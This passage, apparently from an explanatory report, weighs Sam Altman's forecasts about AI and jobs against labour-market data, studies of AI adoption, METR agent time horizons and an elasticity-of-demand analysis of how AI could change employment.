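The job market of 2026 fits that forecast better than it fits the one about customer support. Axios reported that in late May, openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed were up more than 18% from a year earlier, while openings of all kinds were down 4.3%. The rise began from a low base, because openings for software engineers had fallen sharply after early 2022. If they had fallen from 100 to 40, an 18% increase would bring them back only to 47. Openings also measure how many people employers want to hire rather than how many they employ.

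Official projections do not suggest a collapse either. Software developers are not on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' list of the 30 American occupations that are projected to lose the most jobs by 2035. The list includes two related occupations, computer user support specialists (down 3.5%) and systems administrators (down 4.1%).

Software development has not disappeared as a job category, but the work has changed a good deal. Developers spend less time writing code and more time designing systems and reviewing what AI has written, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*. Junior developers have fared worse than senior ones, which is a serious problem for graduates. The occupation may be closing to beginners while remaining a good one for those already in it.

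### Marketing, copywriting and translation

Altman's forecast that AI would do 95% of the work marketers outsource is not due yet, because it depended on AGI, which he expected around 2029. OpenAI's researchers had ranked writers, interpreters and public relations specialists among the occupations most exposed to AI.

None of these occupations is on the official list of the 30 largest projected losses. Their absence is weaker evidence than that of software developers, because the list ranks occupations by the number of jobs lost, and the smallest projected loss on it is 13,200. An occupation with 60,000 jobs could lose a fifth of them and not appear.

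Headcounts are also a poor measure of this kind of work. Many copywriters and translators are freelancers, so when a client uses AI instead of hiring them, the lost work doesn't appear as a layoff or a smaller payroll. A translator who now corrects machine drafts for half the fee still counts as a translator, and a marketing department could stop paying its agency without cutting any of its own staff. In these trades, the harm would show up in incomes sooner than in employment. It is therefore too soon to say whether these occupations are shrinking or only changing, though nothing suggests that they have vanished.

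### Did Altman repeat the customer support forecast in Sydney?

Two outlets drew opposite conclusions from the interview of 26 May 2026. Axios wrote that Altman had been "wrong" to predict the loss of whole job categories, while The Next Web wrote that he had "conceded" that some, including customer support, "will largely disappear". Neither printed a quotation from Sydney to support its version.

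The Next Web credited Reuters, but the Reuters report doesn't mention customer support, and neither do the accounts by Commonwealth Bank and Morrissey. The most telling omission is in *Sam Altman Softens Stance on AI Replacing Jobs* (Willing, 2026), which appeared in a trade publication for the contact-centre industry, whose readers would have cared most. The article treated "totally, totally gone" as something Altman had said previously. Cyber Daily, also writing about the Sydney interview, correctly dated the phrase to July 2025.

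The Next Web almost certainly mixed old remarks with new ones. It wrote that Altman expected AI to replace customer service "done over phone or computer". That closely matches what he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in September 2025. Roche reported then that Altman was "confident" that many people who provided support "over a phone or computer" would lose their jobs. The Next Web article also says Altman met Shigeru Ishiba as prime minister of Japan "in the spring", although Ishiba had left office in October 2025. Only the recording could confirm that Altman did not bring up customer support, because the published accounts quote only part of the 45-minute conversation.

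So far as those accounts show, Altman had not publicly withdrawn the forecast by May 2026 either. His last clear version of it dates from September 2025. His discovery that he disliked letting AI write his messages does not necessarily mean he changed his mind about customer support, though Willing discussed it as relevant to that industry. In July 2025 he had said that it didn't bother him at all to reach an AI when he called a company for help, and a person can easily feel that way and still want human colleagues.

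### False, early or undecided?

| Occupation | Evidence | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service, United States | 2,982,900 jobs in 2022; 2,666,000 in 2025 | Shrinking |
| Call centres, worldwide | 5.3% below the peak of December 2023 | Shrinking |
| Contact centres, Philippines | 1.68 million in 2025, up about 60,000 | Growing, with slower growth forecast across outsourcing |
| Software development | Openings up more than 18% in the year to May 2026 | Tasks changed; no sign of collapse |
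| Marketing, copywriting, translation | No good measure of lost freelance work | Unclear |

Altman's phrase "totally, totally gone" was false as a description of the present when he said it, and it is still false in late 2026. It is undecided as a forecast. Altman gave no date, so no number of surviving call centres can refute it, and describing it as merely early would assume that it will come true.

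Other forecasters did give dates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 2.5 million Americans to be working in customer service in 2035. If that is even roughly right, Altman's forecast will have failed for any date up to then. In September 2025 Tod Famous of Crescendo, a company that sells AI for customer support, predicted that more people would be working in customer service three years later. The consultancy Cavell expected the number of contact-centre agents worldwide to rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million by 2029. Roche reported both predictions, and Revelio's figures have so far moved in the opposite direction.

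Altman's forecast to Carlson was milder than the one he made in Washington, and it may be coming true. He told Carlson that "a lot of" support workers would lose their jobs, not that the occupation would disappear. The number of American support workers had already fallen by more than 300,000, although nobody has established how many of those losses AI caused.

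## Has AI removed or created jobs overall?

Nobody has shown whether AI has so far removed more jobs than it has created. In the United States, its effect on total employment has been too small to separate from the effects of other factors. In July 2026, Altman nevertheless wrote that he was "pretty sure" AI had been net job-creating so far, and added, "This is not what I expected."

The Decoder quoted both remarks but mentioned no figure or study that Altman offered in support. He posted them on X on 12 July, according to DoNews' *奥尔特曼称AI迄今创造新就业机会* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief, though it may still have been 11 July in California. The post itself may give his reasons, so it is worth checking before quoting the claim.

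The July claim goes well beyond what he said in Sydney. If AI had removed 200,000 more jobs than it created, the July claim would be false, but his Sydney remarks about jobs could still be true.

### Why the net effect is hard to measure

Nobody can observe what employment would be without AI, even at a single firm. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used payment records from Ramp, an American company that processes corporate card and bill payments, to track firms' spending on freelancers after ChatGPT's release. The firms that had relied most on online freelance marketplaces cut that spending, and for each dollar they cut, they spent about three cents more on AI.

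The freelancers lost a dollar, but the firm still has 97 cents of it. It may use the money to hire a salesperson, lower its prices so that its customers have more to spend elsewhere, or pay its owners a bigger dividend. The new sales job would not appear in a count of lost freelance work, and nobody counting sales jobs would trace it to AI. Stevens warns that his results show substitution within firms and do not imply that AI reduces employment overall.

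AI's effect on jobs is also hard to see in national totals. American employers have about 160 million people on their payrolls and hire more than 5 million a month. In November 2026 payrolls fell by 6,000, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and the government also took 78,000 jobs off its earlier figures for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated in June that AI was removing about 11,000 jobs a month. That is a seventh of the 78,000-job revision, so an effect of this size could continue for years without anyone noticing it in the monthly total.

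### No apocalypse so far

There has been no jobs catastrophe, which would be much easier to see. American unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026 even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics called payrolls "essentially unchanged", as quoted in Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026). Economists quoted in Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) found it confusing that jobs and unemployment had both fallen. The two figures come from separate surveys, one of employers and one of households, which often disagree for a month or two. Neither figure suggests anything close to the 10% to 20% unemployment in Amodei's forecast.

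Americans are not losing their jobs unusually fast, though hiring has been weak. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of payrolls. New claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, which Goldman called the lowest in the history of the series.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, has looked for subtler signs of upheaval by tracking the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. If clerks fall from 30 to 25 of every 100 workers, the mix has changed by five percentage points, even if the five former clerks found other work. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the lab's researchers reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. Instead, they found a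 broadly stable labour market over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

In data to March 2026, the lab still found no significant change in how fast the mix of jobs was shifting, or in how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stayed unemployed. On 14 October 2026 it reported no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

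The stable mix of occupations is good evidence against a large upheaval, but it could hide smaller changes. The mix would stay the same if AI removed one job in 20 from every occupation, though 8 million people would be out of work and the unemployment figures would show it. It would also stay the same if accounting firms hired fewer juniors and more seniors, since both are accountants. And a stable mix cannot confirm Altman's claim in July that AI has created jobs.

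*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, did find that unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were not leaving or losing their jobs any faster, but once unemployed they took longer to find new ones. This seems to contradict Yale's finding on the length of unemployment, but the effect may just be small enough that one method could detect it and another miss it. For example, if the chance of finding work in a given month dropped from 30% to 27%, the average search would lengthen from about 3.3 months to 3.7.

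Job advertisements also point to weak demand in exposed occupations, but they are too erratic to be conclusive. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) puts the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations at 29% in September, down from 40% in July. AI's effect on hiring can hardly have shrunk by a quarter in two months, so some of the gap must have another cause.

AI could also hurt workers without reducing the number of jobs. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. They detected no effect on employment, but real wage growth in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6.7% after 2023. It fell by 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, with no significant decline for top earners. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year or more,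 or about $4,800 for each of 5.8 million workers.

That would partly bear out Altman's 2023 warning that income would move from labour to capital, but it needs confirmation. Low-paid service workers are unlikely to suffer most from a technology that people use mainly for office tasks, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found hardly any link between exposure and base pay in the ADP records. Apollo, where Edlich and Slok work, published the paper itself.

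There has also been no recession since ChatGPT's release, so the evidence so far doesn't show how AI affects jobs during one. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs examined several decades of data and found that companies tend to automate jobs when the economy slows. The share of Americans in routine work, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady in good years, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Lichtenberg (2026) reported these results in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, along with Briggs's estimate that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers.

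In June Briggs had translated that 9% into about 15 million people over a decade, an average of 125,000 a month. That is 11 times the net monthly loss that Goldman estimated at the time. The two numbers measure different things, since a displaced worker who finds another job adds nothing to the net loss, and Briggs had first described the 15 million as people who would be "reallocated to new positions". Still, if his account of history is right, three or four calm years of growth are not very reassuring.

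### AI washing and the layoff counts

Most headline numbers about AI and jobs count layoffs that companies attributed to AI, and Altman has cast doubt on them. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he told CNBC-TV18 that there was "some AI washing", with companies blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and also "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs". He said he did not know the proportions. In the same interview, he said he expected people to find new kinds of jobs but thought the effect of AI doing existing ones would "begin to be palpable" in the next few years (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*).

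AI washing is tempting because chief executives sound more modern when they attribute layoffs to AI than to falling sales. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, told Rogelberg that companies were using AI to explain away poor results caused by cautious consumers and geopolitical tension. Executives give a different account when they are not announcing layoffs. In February 2026, the National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of thousands of senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nearly 90% said that AI had had no effect on employment over the past three years.

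The best-known count of job cuts attributed to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and records the reasons employers give for cuts. Ellison, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that the firm counted 87,714 such cuts in the first five months of 2026, or 22% of all announced cuts. That is about 17,500 a month, or roughly 1% of the 1.6 million layoffs in a typical month, most of which employers never announce.

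The count also varies widely from month to month. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May but only 1,265 in October. AI models improved over those five months, so a change in their abilities cannot explain the thirtyfold drop. A few large employers probably account for much of the peak, and some companies may have stopped finding AI a convenient explanation.

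Layoff counts can also understate AI's effect on jobs. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees announces 100 layoffs and blames AI, although weak sales would have forced 60 of them anyway. Over the same year, it leaves 80 vacancies unfilled because AI can do the work. Without AI, the company would have 120 more employees, because it would have kept 40 of the people it laid off and filled the 80 vacancies. The announced figure of 100 is therefore too low, even though it includes 60 layoffs that AI didn't cause. The research on entry-level jobs found that the decline came mostly from reduced hiring, so layoff counts may well miss more losses than they wrongly attribute to AI.

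Some cuts fit neither of Altman's two descriptions. Andy Challenger, whose firm keeps the count, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". A company might dismiss 50 people to pay for computing power, even though no AI does their work. AI has not displaced these workers, because their work stops or goes to colleagues, but the losses still count in AI's net effect on jobs because the workers would have kept their jobs if AI did not exist.

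### Do firms that buy more AI hire more people?

Supporters of Altman's July claim can point to *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), which appeared less than two weeks before he made it. The study combined Ramp's payment records with Revelio Labs' data on who works where, taken from online career profiles, to follow 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

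The researchers ranked adopters by how much they spent on AI per employee in those first three months. The top third averaged about $34 a month, and the rest less than $3. They compared each group with firms that had not yet bought AI but would later spend at a similar intensity. Over two years, headcount at the heavy spenders grew 10.2% more than at their comparison firms, and entry-level headcount grew 12% more. Even their customer service teams grew. Employment at the lighter spenders did not change measurably.

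Kharazian and colleagues conclude that the results "counter predictions that AI adoption will lead to broad job loss". The results are much stronger evidence against the narrower idea that every firm that adopts AI starts shrinking. The study's strengths are that it observes what firms paid for AI instead of guessing their use of it from occupations, and that it doesn't simply compare adopters with firms that never bought AI, which were already growing more slowly.

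One objection is that growing firms buy more AI. The typical heavy spender had already grown by 8.9% in the year before it adopted AI, compared with 1.6% for firms that never adopted it. About a third of all adopters had venture capital, compared with fewer than a tenth of the other firms. A start-up that has just raised money will hire people and buy software for them in the same few months, and its headcount would have risen without the software.

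Comparing early adopters with later ones removes only some of this problem. If it removed all of it, the two groups should have grown at similar rates before the early adopters bought AI. For the heavy spenders, growth differed significantly in 3 of the 11 earlier months checked, while chance alone would produce a significant difference in about one month in 20. The later gap also seems too large for AI purchases alone to explain. It reaches 32% after 18 months and 57% after two years, though few firms had used AI that long. At $34 per employee per month, an average heavy spender with 27 employees paid about $11,000 a year for AI, less than a tenth of one salary at such a firm.

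These firms are also tiny, which matters for any conclusion about national employment. The 1,664 heavy spenders had roughly 44,000 employees in total before adoption, so growth of 10.2% is about 4,500 jobs. The 3,969 lighter spenders were much larger and employed about 770,000 people. Their estimated decline of 0.6% would be about 4,600 jobs, which would cancel the gain. This is only a rough calculation, because that decline is well within the margin of error and the researchers averaged over firms, not workers. Still, most of the people in the sample worked at firms where AI made no detectable difference to employment.

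Ramp has a commercial interest in the result because it makes money from what companies spend. Two of the three researchers work there, and the third works for Revelio, which sells the workforce data. These ties are a reason to look for independent confirmation, but not to dismiss the paper, which openly reports checks that gave awkward results.

Hosseini and Lichtinger found the opposite for beginners, but the adopters in their study were larger companies, so both results could be true of the firms studied. Neither result can show whether AI has raised or lowered employment nationally. If a start-up with good AI tools doubles its staff by taking customers from an older rival that then lays people off, the data will show job growth at the start-up, even though total employment may have fallen.

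### Net job-creating so far?

Goldman has come closest to estimating AI's overall effect on jobs. In April 2026 its economist Elsie Peng estimated that AI had eliminated roughly 25,000 jobs a month over the previous year and added about 9,000 a month by making workers more productive. The net loss was 16,000 a month, according to AlgeriaTech News' *The Math Behind 16,000 Monthly Job Losses*. By June the bank had lowered its estimate of the net loss to 11,000. Both net figures come from a model, so they depend on Goldman's assumptions about which work AI replaces and which it assists.

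In a more recent note, from August, Goldman's analysts wrote that AI's effect on hiring was "clearly visible" in employment data but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). In December they named marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs as affected. Outside manufacturing, industries that use more AI have had weaker job growth, and Goldman calls the relationship statistically significant.

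AI has also created jobs in the construction of data centres, the buildings full of computers that it runs on. Goldman estimates that construction employment in the trades and places involved is 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022, up from the 212,000 estimated in its June report.

| Goldman Sachs figure | Size | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Announced layoffs attributed to AI, May 2023 to October 2026 | 208,000 | Vacancies never filled, quiet cuts, freelance work |
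| Modelled net loss, year to April 2026 | 16,000 a month | Data-centre construction |
| Modelled net loss, June 2026 | 11,000 a month | Data-centre construction |
| Construction jobs tied to data centres, above trend since 2022 | 319,000 | Whether the builders would have had other work |

Lichtenberg rightly warns against comparing the 208,000 and 319,000 figures directly, since the first counts only what companies announced and the second is an estimate of growth above a trend. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't show that AI has created 111,000 jobs.

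The modelled losses make a fairer comparison, and the result favours Altman more than one might expect. Goldman's estimate covers industries that AI affects directly, so it almost certainly excludes construction workers. Losses of 11,000 jobs a month would take 29 months to cancel out 319,000 construction jobs, and losses of 16,000 a month would take 20. If the losses only reached that scale in 2025, there could still be a net gain in jobs. The building boom also supports jobs elsewhere. In November, when total payrolls fell, makers of fabricated metal, computers and electronics added 6,500 jobs.

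But the construction figure overstates how many jobs AI has created. With unemployment at 4%, many electricians on data-centre sites would otherwise be wiring hospitals or flats, so not all of their jobs are additional. The work also ends when the building is finished, whereas a company that has automated its invoices will not rehire the clerks. And Altman's audience was worried about whether AI would do their jobs, and may not have been thinking about construction work.

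The largest uncertainty is how many white-collar jobs AI kept employers from offering. If AI accounts for a little over a fifth of the Burning Glass Institute's estimated shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, that loss equals the entire gain in construction jobs. If AI accounts for a twentieth, or 75,000 jobs, Altman is probably right about the United States. No study has measured the share well enough to show which is closer. Almost all the evidence is also American, while Altman, as quoted, named no country.

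So the July claim could be true, but Altman had no good reason to be "pretty sure" of it. "No apocalypse so far" is a much safer statement, because it would be true even if AI had eliminated a few hundred thousand jobs.

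## Why did stronger models not bring the job losses Altman expected?

AI improved about as fast as Altman had said it would, but it eliminated fewer entry-level jobs than he expected. This is probably because AI still fails too often to take over most whole jobs, and because most employers make little use of it. In some occupations, customers also buy much more when prices fall, so people stay employed even where AI does most of the work.

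### Was he "roughly right" about the technology?

Some of Altman's technology forecasts are easy to check because he named years. In "The Gentle Singularity" he gave 2025 as the year for working agents, 2026 for systems with novel insights and, less confidently, 2027 for useful robots. The first two forecasts have held up well, and the third is not due yet.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures agents by their **time horizon**. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an agent is expected to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that would take an expert two hours.

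In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The exact lengths are uncertain. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that errors in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but barely changed the doubling time.

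Agents improved quickly enough to surprise the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure is close to her January guess, although it comes from different tasks.

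The best evidence of novel insights comes from mathematics. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP is not equal to VNP. This question, an algebraic version of the P versus NP problem, had been open since the late 1970s. The permanent of a matrix has the same formula as the determinant, but without the minus signs. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in his blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

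A month earlier OpenAI had released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues objected only that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof relies on.

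OpenAI also met a target it had set itself. In autumn 2025 it announced that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reported that the company had reached this goal. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

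Altman did worse when he combined a forecast about technology with one about business. In January 2025 he wrote that agents might "materially change the output of companies" that year. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. Profit is not the same as output, but if agents had changed what most companies produce, more of them would probably have reported an effect on profit. Altman was "roughly right" about what AI would be able to do, but not about what companies would do with it.

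### A long task is not a job

A 27-hour horizon does not mean that AI can replace an employee for three working days. METR gives three reasons why even an agent that can handle eight-hour tasks could not automate every job. METR's test tasks suit somebody with little background knowledge, such as a new hire or a freelancer, whereas experienced staff rely on what they know about their firm. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have precise instructions and results that a program can score, while most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing work that a program cannot score.

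The first of those reasons offers little protection to beginners. If AI performs like a new hire who doesn't know the firm, employers can use it instead of hiring a beginner.

A 50% success rate is also less useful than it sounds. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR gave it tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. An employer could safely hand over the first third if they knew which tasks those were, but otherwise they would have to check everything.

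OpenAI's figures on its own researchers show how much harder real work is. The company estimated that in October 2026, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

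The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He estimated that METR's trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026 at an 80% success rate, 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because he had to reconstruct METR's trend from another index of AI ability, and he acknowledges the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. But even if the horizon for real tasks is ten times his estimate, an agent that is reliable for only two hours is a long way from replacing an office worker.

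Work that calls for judgement is harder still for AI. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that the newest models were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

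The unreliability of AI models explains much of why the job losses Altman expected did not come between 2023 and 2025, when even the best agents could handle only short tasks. This explanation is quickly becoming weaker, since the success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

### Do people want to deal with people?

In Sydney, Altman gave a more personal explanation, based on his experiment with letting AI handle his email and his messages on Slack, an office chat service. Commonwealth Bank quotes him as saying that such communication takes "a huge amount of my time" and that he could not imagine outsourcing it to an AI "anytime soon". He concluded that people care about people and "don't care about machines that much".

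Altman's experiment is a single anecdote about a very unusual job, and it explains why AI has not replaced chief executives much better than it explains why AI has not replaced beginners. People who write to the head of OpenAI want his opinion or his attention, and software can give them neither. But few people care who does a junior accountant's work, such as matching a company's invoices to its bank statements.

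Customer support provides better evidence, because the work consists of talking to strangers. Klarna started recruiting human agents again after quality suffered. The economist Richmond (2026) wrote in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI, that AI may already be able to do nearly all the tasks of an online customer service representative, but that many people still prefer to speak to a person. That preference protects a job only if somebody will pay for it. For example, an airline passenger may prefer a human agent but still book with a cheaper airline that has none.

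Altman also expects part of the problem to disappear. He told Comyn that companies were making agents work through channels designed for people, such as email and chat, and that agents would eventually use the same data and systems in other ways. If so, much routine office communication could happen between machines, without people having to receive messages from them.

### Firms and customers change slowly

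In August 2026 Altman gave a broader explanation to David Senra, who hosts a podcast about company founders. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes him as saying that when GPT-4 arrived in 2023, he thought there would very quickly be "much more disruption, with the software business up for grabs right away". He said he was wrong about the speed because "the economy just has so much inertia", and people kept buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time* quotes his conclusion that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines" and his remark that changing people's behaviour "is much harder than the tech nerds realize".

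According to these quotations, his mistaken expectation dates from 2023, but it concerned the software business. If a new software company takes customers from an old one, programmers may move to the new one. In the passages quoted, he did not tell Senra how many jobs he had expected to be lost.

Altman had already used the inertia argument on *Hard Fork* in June 2025, when he disputed Amodei's forecast and told the audience that society does not change that fast. UC San Diego added at the time that many companies still struggled to modernise how they bring in new employees, let alone rebuild their work around AI. An explanation given in advance deserves more trust than one given later, but Altman's early use of this one makes his surprise in 2026 harder to understand.

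The inertia explanation fits much of the economy but not programming. Altman told Comyn that companies' use of AI coding tools was "truly one of the most rapid adoptions of new technology" he had seen in large businesses, and that they moved quickly because they feared becoming uncompetitive. He added that nobody had a "playbook" for introducing the tools quickly across a whole company while keeping people productive and secure. Inertia can explain why an insurer has not changed its claims department, but not why firms that took up coding tools quickly still want programmers.

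Jez Corden, who wrote the Windows Central article, rejected the inertia argument. He thought most people just did not find AI very useful, and said a chatbot had recently invented links to his own articles. His experience is as anecdotal as Altman's, and it is hard to reconcile with the growing use of chatbots. TechSpot's account of the interview cites a survey which found that almost 49% of American adults used them, up from 33% two years earlier. But Corden may be partly right, because a chatbot can be useful enough to consult every day and still make too many mistakes to take over a job.

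Altman compared people's habits to those of customers who kept visiting Blockbuster, a chain of video rental shops, when Netflix was already renting DVDs by mail. If the comparison holds, inertia may only delay job losses. Blockbuster's customers eventually changed their habits, and the chain went bankrupt in 2010, 13 years after Netflix was founded.

### Most employers use AI lightly

Adoption figures support Altman's description of the economy as "still very early". About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg reported in December 2026. The share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

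All of these surveys measure whether people use AI but provide little information about how they use it. A law firm where one partner occasionally asks a chatbot to shorten a letter may count as a user, and so may one that has automated its document review. If most of the quarter of firms that count as users resemble the first, AI has had very little chance to displace workers. The figure could also understate AI's reach if large employers use it more than small ones, because then well over a quarter of employees would work for firms that use it.

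Adoption matters, but computing, a partial test, suggests that light use of AI does not fully explain the missing job losses and that heavy use does not always reduce the demand for workers. The industry uses AI heavily, but openings for software engineers rose by more than 18% in the year to May 2026. Junior developers did worse than senior ones.

### What does it cost to use AI instead of a person?

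*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some of OpenAI's leading researchers ran up agent bills of $23,000 a day, which would come to about $5.3 million per person over 230 working days. These are extreme cases at a company that makes the models and wants its researchers to use them. Most businesses spend very little. Even the heavier spenders in Ramp's payment records averaged about $34 a month per employee, so price can hardly be what stops a typical firm from trying AI.

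For most tasks, checking the work and correcting failures costs more than running the agent. Suppose an analyst who costs her employer $80 an hour has a three-hour task, which costs $240 if she does it alone. An agent's attempt costs $20, she spends half an hour ($40) checking it, and if it failed, she does the whole task herself. At a 46% success rate, the average cost is $20 + $40 + 0.54 × $240, or about $190, which is about a fifth less than without the agent. At 25%, the average cost is $240, so the agent saves nothing. At 79%, it is about $110.

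The success rates in this example are OpenAI's for research tasks and the other numbers are invented, but the example shows why cheaper AI would not by itself lead to many layoffs. Making the agent free would cut the average cost at a 46% success rate only from $190 to $170, while raising the success rate to 79% at the old price would cut it to $110. Employers would therefore probably respond more to better reliability than to lower prices.

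### When AI does nine-tenths of a job

Even reliable, cheap AI might not reduce employment. Amodei, who in 2025 forecast large job losses, has since argued that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill the worker's day. For example, a translator who only has to correct AI drafts could handle ten times as many documents.

Amodei's argument works only if customers want ten times as many documents. Otherwise the agency needs fewer translators, however valuable each one's remaining work is. The argument therefore depends on the **demand response**, which is how much more of a service people buy when AI makes it cheaper. Altman also assumed that demand would grow enough when he predicted that the world's demand for software would keep programmers busy.

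Economists measure this response by the **price elasticity of demand**, *e*, which is roughly the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is 0.5, a 10% price cut increases sales by about 5%. If *e* is constant, the quantity sold is proportional to the price raised to the power −*e*, so cutting the price to a tenth multiplies sales by 10^*e*.

Employment is the quantity sold multiplied by the labour needed for each unit. If AI cuts the labour per unit to a tenth and the price also falls to a tenth, employment is multiplied by 10^*e* × 1/10, or **10^(*e* − 1)**. The third column of the table applies this formula. The last column assumes that labour was only half of the original cost and that the other half, such as rent and equipment, stays the same, so the price falls only to 55% of what it was.

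| Elasticity (*e*) | Sales, if the price falls to a tenth | Employment, if the price falls to a tenth | Employment, if the price falls to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as high | 0.32 of the original | 0.13 of the original |
| 1 | 10 times as high | Unchanged | 0.18 of the original |
| 1.5 | 32 times as high | 3.2 times the original | 0.25 of the original |

In the third column, the number of jobs grows when the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, but only under three generous assumptions. The firm must pass its whole saving on to customers, which it will do only if competition forces it to. Labour must have been the only cost, and AI must cost almost nothing. In the last column, where labour was only half the cost, three-quarters of the jobs disappear even with an elasticity of 1.5.

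The formula also assumes that elasticity stays the same as the price falls tenfold. That is unlikely for many services, because people eventually have as much as they want. Somebody who orders one extra tax return when the price halves will not order nine extra when it falls to a tenth. The formula leaves out changes in wages and quality, and it treats all workers as interchangeable. If AI does the simple nine-tenths of the work and leaves the difficult decisions, the extra jobs may go to experienced people.

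Altman's improvised example on *Hard Fork* was extremely optimistic by this standard. He imagined a company selling 100 times as much after prices fell by 70%, which implies a demand elasticity of about 3.8. Richmond's chart of estimates for American occupations, which OpenAI published ten months later, goes no higher than 1.8. Altman's conclusion about programmers could still be right, because demand for software needs to grow only as fast as each programmer's output, but his figures are a poor guide to how much demand will grow.

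### OpenAI's jobs framework of April 2026

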